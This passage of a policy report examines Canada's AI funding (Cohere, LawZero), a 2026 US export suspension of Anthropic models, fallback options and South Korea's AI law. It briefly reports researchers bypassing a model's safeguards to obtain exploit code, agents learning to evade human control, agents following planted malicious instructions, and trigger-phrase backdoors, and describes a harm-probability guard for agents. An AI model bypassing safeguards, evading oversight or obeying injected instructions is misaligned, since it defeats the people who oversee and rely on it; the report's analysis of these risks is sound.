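Paying in stages gives Ottawa some leverage, which shrinks with each payment. If the government paid in four instalments of $400 million, Cohere would have received $1.2 billion from Canada and perhaps $5.4 billion from everyone else before the last one. It could decide that breaking a promise was worth losing the final $400 million. The most important conditions should therefore apply to the early payments or give Ottawa a right to sell its shares back.

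### The case for a national champion

Solomon gives these reasons for the stake: keeping Cohere's headquarters and intellectual property in Canada, giving Canadians a share of the profits, and gaining influence over the company. Sean Mullin, the former prime ministerial adviser, gives a broader reason in HeadTopics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake*. He thinks Canada and Europe need an option that a foreign government can't control, though he doesn't expect Cohere to replace the American companies.

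Cohere's scores weaken this argument for now. If an American supplier withdrew tomorrow, a hospital could run Command A+, but it could also run a stronger foreign open-weight model on the same machines. The better reason to fund Cohere is that foreign developers may stop publishing their best models. A country without its own team could then neither replace those models nor improve the copies it had. Canada would be paying Cohere to keep such a team working, so the quality of Cohere's next models matters more than its current ranking.

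One argument for concentrating the money is that $1.6 billion divided among 100 startups would give each one $16 million, too little to train a large model. Patrick Pichette of Inovia Capital is among those who favour backing fewer companies, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy looks to shift government from startup supporter to stakeholder*. Inovia is an investor in Cohere, so he has a direct interest in how the money is divided.

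Public ownership may make the spending easier to defend. Ali Asaria, co-founder of the AI company Transformer Lab, told The Logic that without a share of the gains, the public may see federal funding as a way to make founders and investors billionaires (McIntyre, 2026, *Tech leaders welcome new AI funding but warn against government overreach*). But the public also shares the losses, which would be about $40 per person in Canada if Cohere failed after receiving all the money.

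### The case against

Boris Wertz, a venture capitalist, warned in June that private investors move faster than governments, so a federal fund may attract mostly companies that nobody else wants. That criticism does not fit Cohere, since Schwarz, Nvidia and others are investing alongside Ottawa. But *Carney’s $1.6B Cohere deal sparks Liberal insider controversy*, from the partisan outlet Juno News, reports that the Conservative MP David Bexte asked why taxpayers should contribute when wealthy investors are "lining up".

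The government's best answer to Bexte would be that public money secured something private money would not, such as more research jobs in Canada or a limit on foreign control. The government has not published the full terms, so outsiders cannot check whether this is true. Bexte also pointed out that Dominic Barton, whom Carney chose to chair the federal agency Invest in Canada, is a partner at Radical Ventures, Cohere's first investor. This does not show that Barton influenced the deal, but keeping the terms secret makes it harder to dispel the suspicion that he did.

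Relying on one domestic supplier carries some of the same risks as relying on a foreign one. If departments build their systems around North, Cohere can raise its prices, and the departments may be stuck with weaker models. Keith Jansa, who heads the Digital Governance Council, told CTV that developing models in Canada does not guarantee control over the infrastructure they run on or the data they use. Like Tong, he thinks customers' ability to change providers is what matters.

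The risk to data depends on how customers run Cohere's software. The Walrus' *Cohere Is Canada’s Biggest AI Hope. Why Is It So American?* (2025) warned that the partnership could endanger the data sovereignty Ottawa wants to defend. Cohere has offices in San Francisco and New York, which might bring data it holds within reach of American courts. But when a department runs the software on its own machines, Cohere has no data to hand over. Ottawa could require that arrangement for sensitive records without owning shares in the company.

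Cohere has promised to keep its headquarters in Canada, but a foreign company could still buy most of its shares and leave the head office in Toronto. In early 2026, an MP asked Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, whether the company could commit to staying Canadian-owned and headquartered in Canada. She replied, "It's not my role to comment on this." The next day she pledged that the headquarters would stay, according to BetaKit's *Cohere exec pledges AI firm will stay Canadian-headquartered amid merger reports*, but made no equally firm commitment on ownership.

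dpa reports that industry observers also see the new round as preparation for selling shares to the public, which could spread ownership more widely. The Investment Canada Act already lets cabinet block a foreign takeover that would harm national security, whether or not the government is a shareholder. A contract could also give Canada the first right to buy Cohere's shares, or require the company to license its models and training methods to a Canadian organisation before a sale. Command A+ is already partly protected because it is an open-weight model.

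### Owner, customer and regulator

The federal government now owns part of Cohere, buys its products and writes the rules it must follow. AI for All calls for Ottawa to act as a "strategic anchor customer" for Canadian champions. Each of the government's three roles gives officials a reason to be lenient with Cohere in the other two. Rejecting a Cohere product for a federal contract or publishing a bad test result could lower the value of the public's shares.

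If CAISI found that a new Cohere model leaked confidential documents, and the news cut the company's value by 10 percent, the government would lose about $160 million on a full investment. That is more than all the money it has committed to CAISI. A $25 million fine for breaking the proposed privacy law would matter much less, because Canada's share of the loss as a 4.5 percent owner would be just over $1 million, and the treasury would collect the fine. The main danger is therefore that officials delay bad news or avoid looking for it, because a minister has publicly tied Canada's AI ambitions to the company.

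The Canada Development Investment Corporation, a Crown corporation that manages federal assets, negotiated the investment, which provides some separation. But CAISI is part of ISED and advises Solomon, who publicly defends the deal. A frontier law could create the same conflict if ministers set its threshold just high enough to exempt Cohere.

Among the published commitments, only Cohere's promise to keep working with CAISI concerns safety. Cohere already had a memorandum with the institute, so the promise may add nothing. The promise does not require Cohere to submit a model before release, fix problems that testers find, or let testers publish their findings. The government also has not said that a failed safety test would stop a payment.

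Ottawa could still add such a condition when it negotiates later stages, if the contract allows it. Before each payment, Cohere could be required to give its latest model to an outside tester with no financial interest in the result, such as the British government's AI institute. The tester would send its findings to Cohere and CAISI at the same time and publish a summary by a fixed date, leaving out details that could help an attacker. Some delay would be reasonable while Cohere fixed a fault, but ministers should not be able to extend it.

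Purchasing needs a separate safeguard. Departments could compare suppliers on their own tasks with the company names hidden, and publish the scores when they award the contract. The Auditor General could then check each year whether Cohere had won contracts despite scoring lower than its competitors. Departments could also set aside money for changing suppliers, as Tong proposes for critical systems.

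These measures would take Cohere some time and might expose weaknesses that its rivals could keep private. But a good result would convince foreign customers more than a recommendation from a government that owns shares. The safeguards would be failing if CAISI published tests of foreign models but none of Cohere's, or if Ottawa kept paying after the company missed a target without explaining why.

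### LawZero and research on safe AI

At a conference in Montréal in September, Canada and Germany announced a joint investment in LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit. Canada is investing $150 million and Germany €100 million, about the same amount at the exchange rate dpa uses for Cohere's funding. Canada's maximum investment in Cohere is more than ten times its investment in LawZero.

LawZero wants to build AI that helps people understand the world without pursuing goals of its own. Developers usually train an AI agent to complete tasks, and the agent may learn to get around obstacles, including human control. Bengio's alternative, Scientist AI, would generate possible explanations for what it observes and estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It would answer questions without acting on the answers.

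Such a system could also act as a guard for agents built by others. Before an agent carried out an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a separate program would block it if the estimate exceeded a limit:

block the action if P(harm | action, situation) > limit

Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000. If an agent requested a divorce record from an archive's website, the estimate might be one in a million, and the program would allow it. If the agent then added code designed to break into the site, the estimate might rise to 30 percent, and the program would block the request.

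The approach depends on good estimates. A guard that understood less than the agent could miss a harmful plan whose steps each look harmless. A guard that blocked too many harmless actions would be impractical. If an agent took 10,000 actions a day and the guard wrongly blocked 1 percent of them, a person would have to review 100 false alarms a day. LawZero also has to show that a system trained only to predict will not develop goals as it becomes more capable.

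Supporters of safety research often argue that it serves both protection and domestic capacity. For LawZero, the claim about capacity is easier to defend. Researchers in Montréal will learn to build and test advanced models even if the central idea fails. A foreign company can't buy shares in a nonprofit, though it can hire the staff. But LawZero does not offer hospitals or banks a replacement for a foreign chatbot, so funding it gives Canada little to use if access to foreign models is suddenly cut off.

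The benefit for protecting citizens is less certain but could be much larger. If the method works and foreign developers adopt it, it could prevent harms that Canadian law can't reach. Publishing the results would make adoption more likely, because developers everywhere could use them. It would also give away a possible commercial advantage, though Canada would keep the ability to do the work.

The claim is therefore partly right, and Ottawa could strengthen it by connecting its investments in Cohere and LawZero. It could make a later payment to Cohere conditional on the company trying LawZero's guard on one of its agents and publishing how many harmful actions the guard stopped, how many harmless ones it blocked and how much it slowed the agent down. If after several years neither Cohere nor any other developer had used LawZero's work in a product, the funding would have supported good research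 but protected few people.

### Spreading the money more widely

The government is also supporting a Canadian-led consortium that includes Mila and Mozilla, the American organisation behind the Firefox browser. The consortium will develop open-source tools to make AI easier for small and medium-sized businesses to use. Users can inspect and change open-source code, which reduces the risk of getting stuck with one supplier. The project mainly aims to increase adoption, but it would also add to domestic capacity if Canadians learned to maintain the tools.

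A more radical proposal is for the state to own the AI outright. Schneier on Security's *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) asks whether federal compute money will benefit Canadians or end up with American technology companies. A public developer could not be sold to a foreign buyer without the government's consent, but it would need the same foreign chips as Cohere. Public ownership would also worsen the conflict of interest, because the government would be regulating its own product.

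The Canadian Tech Growth Fund would spread $500 million across small and medium-sized companies, sometimes in exchange for shares. At $25 million each, it could back 20 companies. If 19 failed and one grew to 20 times its value, the fund would get its money back, assuming later share sales didn't dilute its stake. A single investment in Cohere lacks this protection against one bad choice, but no company in the fund would get enough money to train a large model.

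| Use of federal money | Amount | Effect on capacity | Effect on protection | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere shares | Up to $1.6 billion | Large, if its next models improve | Small under the published terms | The company falls further behind or foreign investors take control |
| LawZero | $150 million | Moderate: expertise but no substitute for foreign products | Uncertain, possibly large | The method fails or nobody adopts it |
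| Mila and Mozilla consortium | Not published in the budget summary | Small to moderate | Small | Businesses do not use the tools |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | $500 million | Moderate, spread across many companies | None unless Ottawa adds conditions | The fund attracts weak companies |

Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators would rather Ottawa invest in private venture capital funds, as it does under an existing program, and let the fund managers choose the companies. That would address Wertz's concern about speed and keep ministers out of individual deals. But private managers have little reason to pay for national aims such as a Canadian backup supplier, and Ottawa would have less say over safety or the later sale of a company.

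Solomon says the Growth Fund will take some stakes directly, so the government should publish standard conditions before making the first investment. These could cover outside testing, limits on foreign control and public progress reports, leaving only the price to negotiate. Companies would know the terms before applying, and publishing them could not weaken Ottawa's bargaining position because every company would face the same ones.

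## Securing access to foreign frontier models

Canada's investment in Cohere will not soon produce a substitute for the best American models, so Canadian banks, hospitals and network defenders will keep relying on foreign suppliers. In June 2026 the American government showed that it could cut customers off from those suppliers within hours.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

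Anthropic received an export control order from the US Commerce Department on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Governments normally use export controls to keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreign buyers. This order required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). That included foreign employees in Anthropic's American offices. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working.

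Anthropic says that several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The company had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but few officials seem to have tested the opposite claim. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the American export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision had no interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

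Access returned in two steps. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved entities and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. The controls stayed in place for everyone else and for Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026) dates the end of the controls to 30 June, 18 days after they began. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of American organisations, and Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones.

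By then Anthropic had promised the US government that it would provide early access to future models that matter for national security, quickly report serious ways around its safeguards, supply staff and compute for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. It had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but stops more harmless coding requests. Canadian programmers therefore got back a more restrictive product, which Anthropic had changed while negotiating with a government they did not elect.

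The legal basis for the controls was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls so soon that the court may never rule on them. Until a court does, the department could try to impose the same controls on any American model.

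### What Canada lost

The suspension probably did little lasting damage in Canada, mainly because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Few organisations could have come to depend on it, and its users could return to the model they had used the week before. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration in the cybersecurity and technology industries. An order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would be far more disruptive.

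It is unclear whether the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security kept its access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version, after the US order. The centre had gained access on 2 June, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. Two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, confirmed that they kept theirs, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. But the EU's cybersecurity agency, which the Canadian centre resembles more than it does Cisco, lost its access, according to Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, which cites Bloomberg.

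Ottawa could answer that question without helping an attacker, and the timing makes the answer important. While the controls were in force, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand) warned of AI-powered cyber "crises" and urged organisations to strengthen their defences (Nichols, 2026, *Five Eyes alliance warns of potential AI-powered cyber threat “crises”*). One member had just restricted a tool that another was using to strengthen its defences.

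Two days after the order, Carney said nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Cohere reported a "huge" number of enquiries (BetaKit, *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*).

### Geist's proposal

In July, Geist argued in *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat* that Canada could lose access to the most capable models and fall into a second tier of AI countries. Canadian debate about digital sovereignty had concentrated on who could read Canadian data and who owned the data centres, and he argued that it had overlooked this danger. He wants Ottawa to raise the issue in negotiations over the North American trade agreement (CUSMA in Canada, USMCA in the United States). He would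 prefer a legal assurance that Canadian companies will face the same security requirements as American ones, with no exclusion based on nationality. If Canada cannot get that, he wants it placed ahead of other allies.

Geist's equal-treatment clause would have addressed part of the June problem. The order treated people differently by nationality, and the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American. Under the clause, a Toronto bank with the same security as a New York bank could have claimed the same place on the list. The clause would not have helped between 12 and 26 June, when Anthropic had withdrawn the model from Americans too.

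Priority over other allies looks much less attainable. Australia's cyber defenders gained access to Mythos Preview in the same expansion as Canada's, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. Australia and the United Kingdom also share intelligence with Washington and could ask for the same priority. Canada wants allies to build models and computing capacity with it, and asking Washington to put them behind Canada could make them less willing to do so.

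### What Canada could offer

Geist points to the Five Eyes and to NORAD, the joint command that defends North American airspace. But the United States already has both, and Canada could hardly withhold cooperation that its own defence depends on.

A better offer would reduce the American fear that a restricted model might reach an adversary through a foreign customer. Canada has done this before with defence goods. In 1999 the United States cut back a long-standing exemption that let Canadian companies receive many of these goods from American suppliers without a licence. In response, Canada created a program to screen the companies and people who handle them, and the United States restored most of the exemption in 2001. A similar program for AI could require Canadian users of restricted models to vet their staff, keep logs and report misuse. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)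 already sets security requirements for the organisations it admits, so some Canadian users would have little extra to do.

The drawback of the defence precedent is that American rules sometimes made Canadian employers treat workers differently based on where they were born, which conflicts with Canadian human rights law. Ottawa should resolve this conflict before it offers anything.

### Whether the clause would survive

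CUSMA's security exception lets a country apply measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The words "it considers" leave the judgement largely to the government that invokes the exception. Commerce justified the June order on national security grounds, so Canada could have done little to enforce a new access clause subject to the same exception.

Canada could ask for a clause that overrides the exception, but its experience with cars is discouraging. In 2018, Canada obtained a side letter to CUSMA exempting 2.6 million passenger vehicles a year from any future American national security tariff on cars. The letter gave Canada grounds to complain, but the United States still imposed such a tariff in 2025 on the non-American content of Canadian-built vehicles.

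CUSMA's future is also uncertain. Geist reports that the United States has declined to renew it, which could lead to years of negotiation. The agreement remains in force until 2036, but any country can withdraw with six months' notice.

A more modest clause than guaranteed access might hold up better. Washington could promise to tell Ottawa in confidence the reasons for a restriction, consider Canadian applications within a week, and let hospitals and cyber defenders keep using a model they already rely on during the review. Those promises would demand little of the United States, whereas guaranteed access would be hardest to honour in the emergency it was written for.

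### The price in Canadian digital rules

Washington would probably ask for something in return for access, and Canada's digital laws are an obvious target. Ottawa dropped its digital services tax on 29 June 2025 to restart trade talks. The talks resumed, but about a month later Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods to 35 percent, and in October he broke off talks again over a television advertisement.

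Geist counts payments by streaming companies as a second case in which Ottawa gave in. In 2024 the broadcasting regulator ordered large streaming services to contribute 5 percent of their Canadian revenue to Canadian programming. CUSMA largely exempts cultural policies like this one, which protected Canada's right to make the rule, but the United States could still apply pressure because the agreement allows it to retaliate with measures of equivalent commercial effect.

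The United States could next press Canada to drop Bill C-34, because the bill's largest fines would fall on American platforms and chatbot companies. Dropping it in exchange for a clause on access to American models would be a poor trade, since Canada would lose protection that its own regulator could enforce and gain a promise that Washington could suspend on its own judgement. Accepting American incident forms or safety documents would be a much smaller concession, because Canada would benefit from doing that anyway.

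CUSMA already limits how Canada can regulate AI. It forbids governments from requiring access to a company's source code as a condition of selling software, though a regulator can demand code for a specific investigation or examination. CAISI could probably run a model to test it without breaching this rule, but a law requiring every foreign developer to hand over its training code before release would be vulnerable to challenge. CUSMA also bars Canada from requiring companies to use local servers as a condition of doing business, except in government purchasing.

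### Comparing the fallbacks

If Canada can't guarantee access to foreign frontier models, it can prepare for losing that access. The best preparation depends on whether the US government restricts one model or all of them.

| Fallback | One American model restricted | All leading American models restricted | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second American supplier | Works within hours if the customer has prepared | Fails | The same government controls both suppliers |
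| Open-weight model on Canadian machines | Works | Existing copies keep working | Less capable; the customer needs chips and staff |
| Canadian model | Works | Works | Currently much weaker |
| Agreement with allies | Unnecessary in most cases | Could provide shared computing and models | Slow to arrange, and allies face the same restrictions |

A contract with a second American company is the easiest protection to buy, but the two companies' risks of being cut off are linked. On the day Mythos 5 returned to its approved list, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. DW reports that the government had asked for the limit. Suppose, using invented odds, that each supplier has a 4 percent chance of being cut off in a given year. If the risks were independent, a customer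 would lose both in the same year about once in 625 years. If half of the orders against one supplier also covered the other, the customer would lose both about once in 50 years. The events of June suggest that the second assumption is closer to the truth.

Allied governments could pool computing capacity and agree to share any models they had. Marijan argues in *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy* that AI for All points towards such cooperation but doesn't explain how it would work, and that Canada needs a foreign policy covering export controls and alliances. But none of this would restore access to an American model, because the June order treated Germans and Canadians alike.

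### Open-weight models as insurance

Open-weight models give a customer the strongest protection against a supplier withdrawing access, but they are less capable. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. That estimate predates the models of 2026 and measures general ability, so the current gap in a particular skill may be larger or smaller. The gap may have narrowed in cybersecurity. As the June controls ended, a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important tests, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back*.

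Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Geist calls relying on Chinese AI a "non-starter". He is right about services that run in China, where the authorities could demand Canadian users' data. A model downloaded to an isolated Canadian machine sends nothing to its developer, so the remaining danger is how the model behaves. In September 2025, the American government's AI testing centre reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The centre had an incentive to find this, and the model is now old. But a developer could also train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, which testers might never type.

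This makes a Chinese model a bad choice for an agent that reads email from strangers and can send payments. It is a more reasonable emergency choice for checking code on a machine with no internet connection, with people reviewing every result. CAISI could test the leading open-weight models from any country, without needing the developers' permission, and publish the tasks for which each is acceptable.

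### Eighteen days without the best model

In April the federal banking regulator warned banks that models such as Mythos "significantly compress" the time available to deal with risks, according to CNA's *Canada regulator cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos in warning to banks*. It is unclear which Canadian banks use Mythos, if any. Suppose one uses a similar model to check its own software and finds ten serious flaws a day, then loses access for 18 days. An open-weight fallback finds seven of the ten each day. When the better model returns, it immediately finds all the flaws the bank missed.

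The table multiplies the number of missed flaws by the average time they stayed hidden, which gives a rough measure of the attackers' opportunity. All the inputs are invented.

| Preparation | Flaws found late | Average delay | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 180 | 9 days | 1,620 flaw-days |
| Fallback that takes five days to set up | 89 | 11.6 days | about 1,030 flaw-days |
| Fallback the bank has already rehearsed | 54 | 9 days | 486 flaw-days |

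Rehearsing the switch to a fallback model cuts exposure by more than half compared with setting up the same fallback in an emergency. A better model would help less. If the unrehearsed fallback found eight flaws a day instead of seven, exposure would still be about 940 flaw-days. A bank with a limited budget should therefore rehearse switching to an adequate model before paying for a slightly better one.

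The fallback may find fewer than the seven in ten flaws assumed here. A three-month lag in June would have left the bank with tools from mid-March, before Anthropic announced the first Mythos model on 7 April. The lag would make little difference for summarising documents or answering customers, and the bank could use one of Anthropic's older models for those tasks until the order ended.

### Strict rules and foreign releases

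Canada's own rules could also reduce its access to foreign models. A long compulsory test might delay or deter a release, and companies have delayed AI products in some markets before. But if Canada required no testing, Canadians would be relying on the US government's judgement about which models are safe. Here the goals of protecting citizens and taking part in advanced AI conflict most directly.

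| Product | United States | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | February 2024 |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | April 2024 |

Regulation caused some of the European delays. Google postponed Bard's European launch after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not received enough information, and Meta paused its plans in 2024 after the same regulator objected to training on people's posts. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones for about five months and blamed an EU competition law. None of these cases involved a rule about severe risks from frontier models.

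Canada waited longer than Europe for both Bard and Claude, although it had no general AI law. Regulation may have contributed to the delay, since AIDA was before Parliament and Google was fighting a Canadian law on payments to news publishers. But a company with limited staff might also launch later in a small market for commercial reasons, even if the rules there were weak. Strict rules do not always delay a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day in August 2025, five days after the AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models began.

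The type of rule probably matters more than its strictness. A duty to report incidents after release gives a developer no reason to delay release. A 20-day Canadian test adds 20 days if it starts when American testing ends, but no time if it runs during a 30-day American test. Canada should therefore ask to receive the model at the same time as the American testers. The British AI institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, so a middle power can get early access. That access let the British government form its own view of the model, though it did not protect British users from the suspension.

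Ottawa could publish each major model's release dates in the United States and Canada. If the gap widened after a Canadian rule took effect but stayed the same in similar countries without such a rule, the rule would be the likely cause. If Canadians got every model on the first day but CAISI had tested none of them, Canada would be depending entirely on the American tests.

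## Binding rules with public investment in South Korea, France and Germany

South Korea, France and Germany each already have a binding law for developers of powerful AI models and spend public money on domestic developers. Canada is trying to reconcile these two policies. The table has short answers to the questions that matter most to Canada.

| Question | South Korea | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
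| What must frontier developers do? | Manage the risks of models above 10²⁶ FLOP that also meet two other tests | Document every general-purpose model, and manage the risks of those above 10²⁵ FLOP | Same EU law as France |
| Who tests models? | A national safety institute; the science minister can inspect companies | The European Commission, which can compel access | The European Commission |
| How much public money goes to compute? | 3.9 trillion won (about $4 billion) planned from 2027 | Part of a supercomputer costing more than €500 million | Half of a €500 million supercomputer |
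| Which developers does the state back? | LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage | Mistral | No single German company, though it is investing in LawZero in Montréal |
| What has happened since? | Better models, still well behind the leaders; almost no enforcement | Mistral has grown quickly; enforcement began in August 2026 | Aleph Alpha agreed to merge with Cohere |

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

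South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, less than two weeks before AIDA lapsed in Canada. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, it regulates only high-impact AI, generative AI and very large "high-performance" systems.

The high-impact category resembles AIDA's and includes hiring, lending, health care, education and criminal investigation. Companies must tell users about the AI, manage its risks and keep a human in charge. They classify their own systems and can ask the science ministry if they are unsure. The ministry had received only about ten requests by September, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다* (2026). It is making its guidelines more specific, so it apparently thinks the categories are unclear, though the small number of requests may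 mean that companies find them clear.

For generative AI, the main duty is to tell people that a machine made the content. The frontier rule is much narrower. According to *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (윤, 2026), it covers a system only if the system was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, uses the most advanced technology, and could seriously endanger basic rights. The developer must then identify and reduce the risks and monitor the system continuously.

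The compute figure is the same as California's, but the other two tests give a company more room to argue that its model is exempt. In September 2025 the ministry said that no model in the world had reached the threshold, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. That was doubtful, because Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released two months earlier, used about five times the compute figure.

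The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won, or about $31,000, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. That is negligible for an American developer with $40 billion in revenue. The minister can also inspect companies and order them to suspend or correct a service, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. These powers are a more serious threat than the fine. The Act also requires large foreign companies to appoint a representative in South Korea, and the ministry can fine those that don't, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

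According to the International Trade Administration, an American government agency, the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least the first year, except where AI causes serious harm, such as a death. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves. South Korean companies therefore have binding duties but little reason yet to fear punishment for ignoring them.

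*One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation, argues that the law's definitions cover ordinary tools, that compute is a crude basis for imposing obligations, and that the law requires paperwork from companies when the government should be judging results. South Korean legislators have tended to see gaps in the law instead. They introduced nine amending bills in about six weeks last summer, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the government designate models that threaten national security, and another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do.

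South Korea can add such rules to its general AI law, the Basic Act. In November a national AI committee told ministries to consider amending the Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, according to OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련*. By then legislators had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in under two and a half years, so the Act had not stopped them from proposing many other laws.

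### The competition to build a Korean model

In June 2025 the South Korean government launched a competition to develop large models domestically. The target was about 95 percent of the performance of the world's best systems, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. Companies in the competition can use government chips, and the weakest teams drop out after each round.

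Five teams entered the first round, which ended in January 2026. The ministry eliminated NC AI and Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company. The ministry said Naver had adapted foreign models, although the rules required teams to train their own from scratch, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. The government had planned to eliminate only one team, so it opened an extra place. Naver and NC AI declined to reapply, and Motif Technologies, a startup, took the place. An official at another startup complained that even forming the required consortium was "a heavy burden", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026).

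In August the ministry eliminated Motif too, although it had the best model by a wide margin on Artificial Analysis's index. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives the scores:

| Team | Index score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | Advanced |

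The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points. Another benchmark was worth 15, expert reviews 35 and user tests 25. The benchmarks together separated the first team from the last by four points, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). The ministry said Motif's model was less usable than the others. Motif objected and asked for detailed scores, but by October only the other three teams remained.

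Some people suspected that teams had tuned their models to the benchmarks. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis about this, and it found no evidence of systematic memorisation, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*.

The South Korean government's claim that its models are catching up depends on Motif's model, which it eliminated. *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배* reports that the best South Korean model trailed the world leader on Artificial Analysis's index by 19 points in January (32 to 51) and 16 points in August (47 to 63). Without Motif, the August gap was 26 points, wider than in January. The ministry also claimed that all four South Korean models beat the leading European and Canadian ones. But Cohere's Command A+ scored 37 at its launch in May, more than two of the four, so the claim about Canada can be true only if Artificial Analysis had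 changed the index by August. Such a change would also make the January and August gaps hard to compare.

Eliminating Motif was defensible if the aim was to get useful products into South Korean offices, but made much less sense if it was to have a strong substitute ready in case foreign models became unavailable. Ottawa has to choose between the same two aims for Cohere, whose published commitments include jobs and infrastructure but no target for model quality.

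LG has improved since August. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026) reports that in November LG's new model scored 74.6 on a test of office automation, while a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek scored 74.9. LG ran the tests itself. It promises "frontier-level performance" by January.

### Chips and the larger programme

The government raised its chip support from about 768 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second. An official valued this at 40 billion won (about $41 million) per team for six months. That is just under US$7 per chip-hour if each team gets 1,000 chips, or about US$20 if the three teams share them. The lower price is far more plausible, so each team probably gets its own 1,000. At that rate, the $240 million in computing support that Ottawa offered Cohere in 2024 would pay for one team's chips for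 nearly three years.

By autumn the ministry had concluded that this was too little. Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister, said the gap with the best models had widened after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The government now plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, about $4.8 billion, in a separate frontier programme. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) reports that the state would take shares, possibly in a new joint company, and that private investors would have to match its investment. About 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, and the rest would buy training data.

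The programme would also bring a state-backed model within reach of the frontier safety rule. Suppose a team runs its 1,000 B200 chips for six months at 40 percent of their top speed, which gives each chip about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

1,000 × (9 × 10¹⁴) × (1.58 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

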